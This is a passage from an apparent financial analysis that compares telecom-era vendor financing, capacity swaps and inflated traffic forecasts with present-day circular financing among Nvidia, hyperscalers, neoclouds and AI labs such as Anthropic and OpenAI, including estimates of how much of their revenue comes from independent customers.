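Carriers also reported revenue without any outside customer by selling network capacity to one another. They usually sold the right to use part of a cable for about 20 years. Swapping capacity could be reasonable, since a carrier with a cable across the Atlantic might need capacity across the Pacific. But during the boom, some carriers made these swaps mainly to report revenue.

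Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year right to use network capacity for $100 million, and each spent $40 million building the capacity it sells. The payments cancel out, so neither ends up with more cash. If the accountants treat the two sales as separate deals, each carrier immediately records $100 million of revenue and $60 million of profit. Each carrier records the capacity it buys as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years, which reduces profit by only $5 million a year. Together the carriers report $200 million of revenue, none of it from households or businesses outside the industry.

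A swap brings in revenue only once, so a carrier that wants to keep growing must arrange a larger one the next quarter. Qwest, a Denver long-distance carrier that took over a local phone monopoly in 2000, came to depend on swaps in this way. Las Vegas Sun's *SEC brings fraud case against former Qwest chief* reports that Qwest disguised swaps as recurring revenue, and that people inside the company compared its reliance on such deals to a heroin addiction.

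The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002 and left out $231 million of expenses. Qwest agreed to pay $250 million. The $3.8 billion covers several kinds of misconduct, so it is only an upper limit on Qwest's improper swap revenue.

Global Crossing, which built undersea and long-distance cables, reported its swaps differently. Its official accounts spread most capacity revenue over the life of the contracts, but it also gave investors "pro forma" figures that included the whole price at once. In 2005, the SEC settled with the company and three former executives over their failure to disclose how much swaps had added to those figures. By then the company had gone through bankruptcy, after filing in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt.

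A lender could have misjudged either company even if the accounts contained no false entries. Each swap was a signed contract between two real carriers, and each carrier's purchase looked like evidence of demand for the other's network. Under the current American standard, described in the previous section, carriers would normally record no revenue from such a swap.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

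Lenders, carriers and equipment makers justified their spending with forecasts of internet traffic, many of which started from the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. *Business Week* printed a similar figure in October 2000. Odlyzko collected these examples in *Internet traffic growth* and found no hard data behind them.

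Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both researchers at AT&T, had already checked the claim. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), they pieced together estimates of the size and use of American networks and found that traffic on the public internet was doubling about once a year, which was still much faster than growth on any other network. The paper came out on 5 October 1998, 16 days before Lucent signed its first credit agreement with Winstar.

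The two rates sound like versions of the same good news, but they diverge very quickly.

| Time elapsed | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12.5 times | 2 times |
| Two years | 158 times | 4 times |
| Four years | About 25,000 times | 16 times |

Coffman and Odlyzko later estimated that American backbones, the main long-distance links of the internet, carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. Traffic grew 13- to 23-fold in four years, close to the prediction of yearly doubling. The range is wide because carriers kept their data private, but no plausible error could explain the gap between 23-fold and 25,000-fold growth.

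The claim was nearly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold, doubling every three or four months, as ordinary people began to use the web. The government-funded backbone that had published traffic statistics closed in 1995, so no public data series showed that growth had slowed again. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, concluded that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade.

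CAIDA also showed that simple arithmetic could have ruled out the claim. Doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic about 16 million times. To produce that much traffic, about 500 million people would each have had to receive data at 1.5 megabits a second all day and night. Most users at the time had slow telephone modems and used them for about an hour a day.

Much of the claim's authority came from UUNet, WorldCom's very large backbone operator, whose managers repeated it in public. In 2010, Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they remembered, and got many different accounts. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNet, objected that its traffic was never the same as the whole internet's. Another engineer guessed that people had confused traffic growth with the growth of the network itself, which was expanding very fast. If so, the reasoning was circular, because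 carriers built capacity to meet expected traffic and then treated the new capacity as evidence of traffic.

The claim affected investment because investors and suppliers used it to judge carriers' plans. A carrier that expected traffic to grow twelvefold in a year could show bond investors a plan in which it quickly filled its network. Lucent checked borrowers' business plans before lending, so a mistaken traffic forecast would have made a weak borrower look safe to Lucent too. Each carrier also planned to win a large share of the same traffic. The equipment makers' rapidly growing sales then seemed to confirm that demand was strong. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, attribute the rise in telecom investment both to the internet's real growth and to the popular belief that it was growing even faster.

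Internet use grew enormously, but more slowly than the optimists expected. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, called even the true rate unprecedented. A carrier that planned in late 1998 for two years of growth at the rumoured rate would have prepared for about 40 times the traffic that arrived. No carrier built that much, but a small fraction of that excess was enough to create a glut.

### Traffic kept growing while supplier revenue fell

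Coffman and Odlyzko date the crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity built or under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Carriers could no longer raise money, so they stopped ordering equipment. US wireline carriers, which provide service over cables, cut their capital spending by about 40% in the downturn, according to Lucent Technologies (2002). WorldCom's bankruptcy filing in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time.

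Lucent's revenue fell by 26% in the year to September 2001 and by another 42% the following year. The sale of its optical fibre business accounts for at most about a fifth of the second fall. Lucent lost $14.2 billion on continuing operations in the first year and $11.8 billion in the second. Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002.

Internet traffic, meanwhile, went on roughly doubling each year. The table sets both at 100 in 2000 and assumes exact yearly doubling.

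| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet traffic | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Lucent's revenue | 100 | 74 | 43 |

Equipment sales fell while use grew because carriers buy equipment to add capacity, and they already had too much. Suppose a carrier has traffic of 10 units and expects it to reach 120 in a year, so it buys enough equipment for 120. If traffic instead doubles each year, it reaches 20, 40 and 80 in the first three years, and the carrier doesn't need to buy more until the fourth, when traffic reaches 160. The supplier has one excellent year and then three with no orders, even though traffic doubles in each of them. Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to balance again within a few years if traffic kept doubling.

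A great deal of fibre lay unused, but press estimates at the time that only a few per cent of long-distance fibre was in use exaggerate the waste. Most of the cost is in digging the trench, so a sensible carrier lays many more strands than it needs at first. Engineers were also learning to send many signals down one strand in different colours of light, so each strand could carry far more than its owner had planned.

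The networks also survived the failure of the companies that built them. IDT, another carrier, bought most of Winstar's assets in December 2001 for a little over $40 million, after investors and lenders had put in several billion. An owner that has paid so little can make money at low prices, which encourage people to use more. The original investors' losses therefore helped traffic grow, but they didn't increase the revenue of equipment makers, which now had to compete with second-hand equipment and idle networks.

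Suppliers lost less from bad loans than from falling sales. Lucent set aside about $4 billion for bad debts and customer financing over the three years to September 2002. Annual revenue from the businesses it kept fell by more than $16 billion between 2000 and 2002. Much of the drop came from large, established carriers that had never needed a supplier's loan but also cut back once they had spare capacity. Lucent would have suffered a severe downturn even if it had lent nothing.

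The lending still made matters worse, because Lucent's own credit deteriorated when its customers most needed its loans. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave Lucent solid investment-grade ratings until December 2000, but by August 2001 both rated it below investment grade. Lucent found it harder to borrow and to sell its customers' loans to banks. By September 2002, it had set aside $950 million against $1.1 billion in outstanding customer loans and guarantees, so it expected to recover very little of that money. In Treasury & Risk (2002), a Lehman Brothers analyst who had long criticized Lucent praised its new treasury staff for having "stemmed the tide of irresponsible vendor financing".

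Supplier revenue therefore first overstated and then understated the growth in internet use. In 1999 and 2000 it reflected forecasts, loans and some fraud as well as real growth, and after 2001 it fell steeply while people used the internet more every year. Lucent's revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion by 2006, when Alcatel took the company over, less than a quarter of its 1999 total.

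## Whether AI financing could end as telecom's did

The telecom boom collapsed because carriers had built for traffic that came years later than they had planned, and many could not pay their debts while they waited. AI financing could end the same way if the labs' revenue grows more slowly than their contracts require and the companies that built the capacity run out of money first. Today's suppliers can absorb much larger losses than Lucent could, and the labs have far more revenue than the new carriers had. However, the industry began to borrow heavily in 2026, and its most expensive assets wear out within a few years.

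The table compares Lucent and its customers with Nvidia and the labs.

| | Telecom, about 2000 | AI, autumn 2026 | Does it favour AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's commitments to customers | 24% of a year's sales | About 32% of a year's sales | No |
| Supplier's gross margin | 42% | 75% | Yes |
| Customers' revenue | $44,000 a year at Jato, an extreme case | $17 billion a quarter at Anthropic | Yes |
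| Installed capacity | Much of the fibre unlit | Chips fully used, according to Nvidia | Yes, so far |
| Life of the asset | Decades for fibre | Four to six years for chips | Partly |
| Debt | Heavy from the start | Modest until 2025, now growing fast | Less than a year ago |
| Buyers | Hundreds of new carriers and a few large old ones | A few hyperscalers and labs, plus neoclouds | Partly |

### What Nvidia could lose

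Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A summary of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), lists $390 billion of commitments for supplies. The remaining $150 billion or so, mostly for customers, equals 32% of a year's sales at the pace of the October quarter, a higher share than Lucent's at its peak.

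The two figures measure different things, though. Lucent had mainly promised loans, which carriers could draw at any time. Most of Nvidia's $150 billion is the Ohio guarantee, which cannot cost anything until the first buildings open in 2028. But the $150 billion leaves out the shares Nvidia already owns, worth $99 billion in July, whereas Lucent seldom took shares in its customers.

Nvidia also earns far more from each dollar of sales than Lucent did. It reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the October quarter, so it could pay the entire $150 billion with about two quarters of that income if sales held up. In an emergency, it could also stop returning money to shareholders, who received $28.1 billion that quarter. Lucent had no comparable income to draw on, and lenders lost confidence in it within a year of the crash.

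Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers may be the bigger danger. They rose 40% in one quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, while revenue rose 20%. The products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of sales at that rate. Nvidia made these commitments because it expects to sell much more. If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers, except under contracts it could cancel or reschedule. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unneeded inventory in 2001 after its customers stopped ordering.

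### Paying customers and busy chips

A lender to Anthropic can examine $17 billion in third-quarter revenue, while Jato had almost no sales when it borrowed. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard fellow whom Smith quotes, says today's AI companies "have tangible products and customers" but are increasing their spending faster than their earnings. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

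AI financing could end as telecom's did even if the customers are real, because telecom carriers failed while internet traffic was doubling every year. Smith titled an earlier post *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints*, and a slight disappointment describes the danger better than a collapse in use does.

AI chips are used more heavily than telecom's fibre was, if Nvidia's managers are right that its cloud customers use them fully. Carriers deliberately laid spare fibre, whereas companies don't buy GPUs to leave them idle. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so idle chips would be a clear sign of a glut.

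Full use of the chips in 2026 shows only that companies didn't overbuild in 2024 and 2025, when they ordered them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of American capacity by 2032. Building it, along with spending on projects that finish later, would cost about $10.3 trillion. That averages 3.6% of GDP each year from 2025, a larger share than the telecom, railroad or electrification booms took. This is a projection, and developers can cancel projects.

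A shortage of electricity may limit overbuilding. A telecom carrier could lay fibre wherever it could dig, but a data centre needs a connection to the power grid, and Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power about as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. The shortage slows construction and gives demand time to catch up, but it can also leave a cloud company with chips and no powered building to run them in.

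### Short-lived chips

In November 2025 Nvidia told analysts that its customers spread the cost of chips over four to six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had argued that the chips were useful for only two or three years. A shorter period lowers reported profits. A cloud company that buys $100 billion of chips records an expense of about $17 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, and $33 billion a year over three.

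A short chip life hurts the owner but helps the supplier recover sooner from a surplus. Suppose an industry owns 100 units of equipment but needs only 60, and that need stays constant. If the equipment lasts five years and a fifth wears out each year, the surplus is gone after two years and orders resume. If it lasts 25 years, the surplus takes ten years to disappear. Growing demand would shorten both waits.

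Waiting for demand is expensive for a chip owner, because two idle years use up 40% of a chip's five-year life, compared with about 8% of fibre's 25-year life. A lender who seizes a cable after a default can wait for traffic to arrive, but one who seizes chips has to rent or sell them quickly, probably while other lenders are doing the same.

Buildings and power equipment make up roughly a third of the cost of a data center campus and last much longer than the chips. An AI bust would therefore leave cheap sites and grid connections for the next owner, as the telecom bust left cheap cable, but the cheap chips it left would be useful for only a few years.

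Lucent's experience suggests that a recovery might not be quick. Lucent sold a lot of electronics, which, like GPUs, age faster than cable, but second-hand equipment still competed with its products. A bankrupt neocloud's GPUs could likewise compete with new ones until they wore out.

### Debt, and the few companies that buy most of the chips

Until recently, the best argument against comparing AI with telecom was that hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent more than $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, over four times their 2020 total of about $97 billion. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Dividends and buybacks also come out of operating cash flow, so the companies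 began shifting to debt before capital expenditure reached that level.

According to Federal Reserve figures reported by Lichtenberg, companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times the total for 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed expects the pace of investment to exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle soon, according to 樊, but adds that hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year.

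Young carriers with little income issued most of the telecom bonds that failed. The largest AI borrowers are among the most profitable companies in the world, and could probably repay their debts even if their data centres earned less than expected. The weaker borrowers are the neoclouds and the developers that borrow against a single tenant's lease. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that moving data centres into separate companies raises the debt on those assets even when the hyperscaler's own debt looks low. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers.

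In January 2026, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* still judged the financial stability risks moderate, but warned that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied. By autumn, 87% of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. With so few respondents, the change in opinion is more informative than the exact percentage.

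Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among a few buyers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products it sold in the October quarter. Sales to everyone else, including neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies, rose by 195% over the year. The growth rates imply that these other buyers' share rose from about 31% to 44%. Nvidia therefore depends less on hyperscalers than it did a year ago and more on other buyers, some of which need its support to buy.

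Because Nvidia depends on rich customers, unpaid bills are unlikely, but large cuts in orders are possible. If hyperscalers cut their purchases from Nvidia by 40%, about as much as US wireline carriers cut their capital spending in the telecom downturn, Nvidia would lose $24 billion of sales a quarter. After about 19 months, the lost sales would exceed the $150 billion of commitments to customers.

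### Wrong-way risk

Banks use the term "wrong-way risk" for a position in which the amount at stake grows as the other party gets weaker. The IMF applied the term to AI in its October 2026 stability report. As Stan quotes the report, suppliers' investments in AI firms lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired".

The losses come in this order:

1. A lab misses its revenue target, and cannot raise as much money as it planned.
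2. The lab cuts its computing plans, so the supplier lowers its sales forecast.
3. New investors value the lab at a lower price, and the supplier writes down its shares.
4. The lab becomes more likely to default, so the supplier's guarantee of its lease becomes a real liability.
5. The supplier and outside lenders now have less money, or less appetite, for the lab's next purchase. The lab cuts its plans again, and the supplier may also offer less to other customers.

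Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip designer expects to sell a lab $10 billion of chips a year at a 75% gross margin. The designer also owns $10 billion of the lab's shares and has guaranteed up to $10 billion of its rent. The lab then does worse than expected and halves its orders, and its shares fall by 60%. The chance that the lab defaults and costs the designer $5 billion rises from 2% to 30%.

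| Loss in the first year | Designer that only sells chips | Designer that also holds shares and guarantees rent |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on cancelled orders | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Fall in the value of shares | None | $6 billion |
| Rise in the expected cost of the guarantee | None | $1.4 billion |
| Total | $3.75 billion | $11.15 billion |

The financing roughly triples the designer's loss from the same bad news. But the designer might never have won the orders without it, in which case the financing also brought profits in the good years that the other designer did not earn.

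Step 5 is the most dangerous because it spreads one company's losses to others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all agreed to invest in Anthropic, so a bad year for Anthropic would affect four suppliers at once. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a similar problem among private lenders. Some direct-lending funds have promised to lend on demand, and borrowers would be most likely to use those commitments when credit tightens, as Lucent's customers did in 2001. Hedge funds and other investors have also borrowed to buy AI shares, and may have to sell when prices fall.

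Wrong-way risk is much weaker when only one lab fails. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, Nvidia's stake in OpenAI loses value, but Anthropic needs more chips and Nvidia owns a stake in it too. The losses add up when all the labs disappoint together, for example because businesses find AI less useful than they hoped. Wrong-way risk also depends on the form of support. AMD's warrant for OpenAI works in the opposite direction, because AMD gives up its shares only if OpenAI buys the chips and AMD's share price is high.

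### What Nvidia and its critics argue

In the November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia made its most detailed case against the comparison with Lucent that Burry and others had drawn. The company said that it did not rely on vendor financing to grow, that its customers paid in 53 days on average, and that its investments were small compared with its revenue. It also said that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

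Nvidia's memo was a strong reply when it was written, but its argument depended on the amounts being small and is now much weaker. Nvidia's share purchases equalled about 3% of its revenue in the nine months to October 2025 and about 20% in the same months of 2026. By July 2026 customers were taking about 60 days to pay, and in August Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee.

In September 2026, Huang denied that the deals were circular, citing the ratio of what Nvidia gets back to what it invests. A high ratio does protect Nvidia, but the deals are circular under this report's definition whatever the ratio is, because Nvidia holds stakes in companies that buy its products. The ratio could also be highest just before a bust, since sales come immediately and any losses on shares and guarantees come later.

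In October 2025, Smith distinguished the worry that circular deals would make a bust worse from the worry that they are a sign of a coming bust. Wrong-way risk supports the first worry, but the second is harder to judge. Supplier financing is a bad sign if suppliers are lending because outside lenders examined the customers' plans and refused, but suppliers may also have more cash and better information than lenders do. Smith's subtitle, "AI companies are borrowing more money to invest more in AI", describes 2026 better than it described 2025.

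Figures support the title of economist Dean Baker's November 2026 article, *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*. Hyperscalers were the leading investors in the 14 deals that the IMF reviewed, and Amazon and Google have each offered Anthropic tens of billions of dollars while selling it computing. But hyperscalers have large businesses outside AI, so a lab's failure would threaten their growth more than their survival.

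Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower, which can collapse when one block is removed. The comparison fits the neoclouds, since one company may depend on Nvidia for chips, investment and a promise to rent its unsold capacity. It fits Nvidia less well, because losing every customer it finances would badly hurt its profits but not make it insolvent. A general fall in orders is a more realistic danger to Nvidia.

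*The Bank of Nvidia* (Dayen, 2026) compares Nvidia to a bank that takes deposits from people who buy its chips and lends against them. A bank can fail when its depositors all demand their money back at once, but Nvidia owes its customers nothing once it has delivered the chips, so it cannot suffer that kind of run. Nvidia is riskier than a bank in another respect, because nearly all its borrowers work in one industry. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend capital and concentration requirements for banks with large AI exposures, but these would not restrict Nvidia's own support for its customers.

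### What November 2026 tested

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, and Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Someone who thought the deals depended on Huang's personal relationships might have expected them to collapse.

This was a weak test of the financing. Nvidia's guarantees and purchase agreements bind the company no matter who runs it, and Kress had managed its finances throughout. A customer's failure to pay would be a much stronger test, because it would show what the stakes, chips and buildings are worth in a bad market.

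Five days after Huang's resignation, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier. This suggests the boom had not already ended, but it is limited evidence because the quarter closed on 25 October, before Huang left, and customers had ordered many of those chips months earlier. Vendor financing also supports revenue, and Lucent was still reporting large sales in the year before its collapse.

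Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, an increase of 12%. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%, compared with 20% in the October quarter. The slower growth is not evidence of a downturn, because companies usually choose forecasts that they expect to beat and Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year, and that it raised its forecast for that year.

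Lenders' terms would be a better test, because lenders lose money if the optimists are wrong and gain little if they are right. The Fed's November report uses data only up to 28 October, so it doesn't show how lenders reacted to Huang's departure. By that date, the extra interest that investors demanded on high-yield bonds had risen slightly since the spring, and on investment-grade bonds it had hardly moved. Funds that lend to mid-sized companies were limiting withdrawals as investors pulled money out. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech on 16 November that hidden exposures can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

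Three weeks is also too short to judge, since banks and developers negotiate large construction loans over months. The most useful comparison in the coming year will be between loans that Nvidia guarantees and loans that it does not. If lenders charge more only for the guaranteed loans, they are probably worried about Nvidia itself. If the loans without a guarantee become more expensive first, lenders are probably losing confidence in demand for computing. Steady terms would be only mildly reassuring, because Winstar went bankrupt less than a year after banks lent it $1.15 billion.

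## How much AI revenue comes from independent customers

The ECB wrote in November 2026 that circular financing makes intrinsic demand "hard to gauge". Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. The overview of the same review blamed the opacity of AI financing on companies that own parts of one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another. Outsiders cannot tell which sales a supplier paid for, but they can use published accounts to work out how large the supplier-funded part could be. They can learn more about the labs, which sell mostly to businesses and consumers outside the arrangement, and especially about Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to go public.

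### Limits on Nvidia's supplier-funded share

A company's supplier-funded share has no exact value because any dollar can replace any other. Suppose a lab receives $10 billion from its customers and $5 billion from a chip designer that buys its shares. It spends $6 billion on the designer's chips and $9 billion on everything else. The designer's money could have paid for $5 billion of the chips or for none, so the supplier-funded share of the order could be anywhere from zero to 83%.

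Analysts can still set limits on how much of a real company's revenue comes from its own support for customers. The lower limit counts only support that the customer cannot spend on anything else, such as chips supplied on credit. The upper limit counts all the support, as if every dollar came back as a sale.

The table is an attempt at this for Nvidia in the six months to 26 July 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $177.8 billion for that period.

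| Nvidia's support, six months to July 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit: extra credit from customers taking 60 days to pay instead of 45 | $16 billion | 9% |
| All growth in customers' unpaid bills | $24.6 billion | 14% |
| Shares bought in other companies | $42.4 billion | 24% |
| Rent to AI clouds for capacity they cannot sell, at most | $3 billion | 2% |
| Upper limit: the last three lines together | $70 billion | 39% |

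The unpaid bills come from Nvidia's balance sheet, which OpenCapital reproduces. Customers owed Nvidia $38.5 billion in January and $63.1 billion in July. The rent assumes that Nvidia pays for all $36 billion of the capacity it has promised to take from AI clouds, spread evenly over six years. The rent may grow, since Nvidia's multi-year cloud agreements of all kinds rose from $12.6 billion to $26 billion during 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, and totaled up to $65 billion by July 2026.

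The lower limit is uncertain because some of the extra credit may only reflect late deliveries, and most buyers will pay within weeks out of their own money. If the extra credit is treated as ordinary business credit, the lower limit is zero.

The upper limit has the same weaknesses as the earlier comparison of Nvidia's share purchases with its revenue. It is too high because some of the money went to Nvidia's suppliers and to the labs' other costs, and too low because it leaves out the chips that neoclouds buy with loans they could not get without Nvidia.

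Sales to buyers that might need help provide a check on the upper limit. In the October quarter, Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to customers other than hyperscalers, or 41% of its total revenue. Some of those customers, such as governments and profitable companies, need no support. But hyperscalers buy many of their chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia finances both labs. The published figures are therefore consistent with Nvidia having funded anywhere from almost none of its revenue to about two-fifths of it. The true share is probably in the lower half of that range, because the upper limit assumes that every dollar returned to Nvidia and counts all trade credit as support.

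### Who paid Anthropic's computing bill

A buyer's accounts can be more informative than a seller's. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, takes the main figures in its profile *Anthropic* from Anthropic's filing. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. In April, its suppliers Amazon and Google together invested $15 billion in it. If Anthropic spent all of that investment on compute, suppliers funded about 80% of the bill. If Microsoft and Nvidia also paid the full $15 billion they had agreed to invest, supplier money could have covered the entire bill.

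But Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over those nine months, after paying for computing. Its customers' payments were therefore enough to cover the whole computing bill without any money from its suppliers. Of the two limits, zero and at least 80%, zero is closer to what happened in this period.

That has only recently become true. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so investors paid for much of its computing that year. Their money still mattered in 2026. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and without such a reserve it would have struggled to persuade cloud companies to sign contracts lasting ten years or more.

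### What the labs earn

OpenAI's revenue run rate was over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Together, their run rates were about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

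Most published revenue figures for the labs are run rates that executives announced or reporters obtained. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, instead used revenue for whole calendar years. They noted that companies publish annualised revenue for only some months, and suspected that the choice of months was biased. Epoch AI, which uses run rates, warns that companies may misstate their performance, intentionally or through differences in accounting.

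One of these figures can be checked against Anthropic's filing. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7% a month. If July's revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, and revenue grew 7% in both August and September, the quarter's total would have been about $17.4 billion. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion, which is within 3% of that estimate, so reporters' figures for Anthropic were sound, at least in that quarter.

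Run rates are more misleading when people read them as a year's revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but earned $4.6 billion that year. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, which matches the annualised rate that Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reach by December. Heninger and Kidd report that OpenAI itself projected $12.7 billion for the year. Comparing 2025 capital spending with the $20 billion figure instead of the $12.7 billion one would overstate OpenAI's customer revenue relative to that spending by more than half.

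### Sales through the clouds

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because the labs record sales through cloud companies differently. Businesses can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which add the charge to the customer's cloud bill and keep a fee. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting the full price as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI reports net, so its revenue includes only what the cloud company passes on.

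龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* summarises a Reuters account of Anthropic's confidential draft IPO filing. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or $2.16 billion, in 2025. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on the 2025 sales, or 16 cents per dollar. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method of counting these sales inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it follows the accounting rules, because it sets the price and delivers the service.

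Both can be right. Subtracting the fees would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 8%. If the same proportion held in July 2026, subtracting the fees would have lowered the $65 billion run rate by about $5 billion and left the two labs' combined run rate at $100 billion.

The gross figure is, however, the better measure of demand. A customer who pays Amazon $1.00 for Claude has spent $1.00 on AI, regardless of who keeps the 16-cent fee. By that standard, OpenAI's revenue is too low, because it leaves out what the cloud companies keep from sales of its models, an amount OpenAI has not published. Adding the cloud companies' revenue from Claude sales to Anthropic's would count the fee twice.

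### Anthropic's customers

Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three clouds' marketplaces, and 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) gives 48%. The clouds are also Anthropic's investors, but they are mostly a sales channel for this revenue rather than its source. The buyer is usually a business that already has a cloud account and finds it convenient to pay one bill. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute with either could delay payment even if the customers were satisfied.

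Sales to companies that are also investors or suppliers are harder to find. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats some investors' guess that they were Cursor, a start-up that sells a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, a rival tool owned by Microsoft. The guess is plausible because both offer Claude to programmers. If it is correct, about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue that year came from Microsoft, which agreed in November to invest in Anthropic and sell it computing.

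Programmers were paying for Copilot and asking for Claude, so Microsoft would not have been buying Claude as a favour to a company it partly owned. But the money still passed between two companies in the arrangement, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it Copilot's customers had already covered.

By 2026 Anthropic depended less on any one buyer. According to Sacra, no customer made up more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months, and the five largest together made up about 25%. In the third quarter, customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue.

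Sales to formally designated related parties would include only some of the sales to insiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". A supplier with these shares could own a valuable stake and buy large amounts of Claude without reaching the usual related-party threshold of about 20% of the votes, although other ties might still make it a related party.

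Fried also reports that Anthropic says 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that many of them were practising distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to enormous numbers of questions. Sales to rival developers are real sales, but the developers are spending their investors' money on research, and Anthropic would lose the revenue if it managed to block them.

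These figures allow a cautious estimate of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from independent customers. If the five largest customers were all suppliers, investors or start-ups living on investors' money, and none of the rule-breakers was among them, they would account for at most 32% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in nine months. At least 68%, or about $22.6 billion, would have come from everyone else. The assumption about the top five is deliberately harsh, but the estimate does not allow for smaller customers who also depend on investors.

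Most of these customers can also leave when they like, which makes their spending stronger evidence of demand. A business that pays each month for what it uses, and could stop tomorrow, reveals more about whether it finds the product useful than a lab that signed a ten-year take-or-pay contract with one of its shareholders. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this freedom to leave as a weakness, and it is one for Anthropic's lenders and landlords. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion of future services, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had committed to spend.

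### Start-ups and prices below cost

A customer can be independent of Anthropic's suppliers and still spend money it did not earn. Suppose a start-up collects $100 from people who use its coding tool and pays a lab $130 for the models behind it, using venture capital to cover the difference. The lab reports $130 of revenue, but the users were willing to pay only $100. If investors stop funding the start-up, it has to raise its prices, use cheaper models or close, and the lab loses sales in each case.

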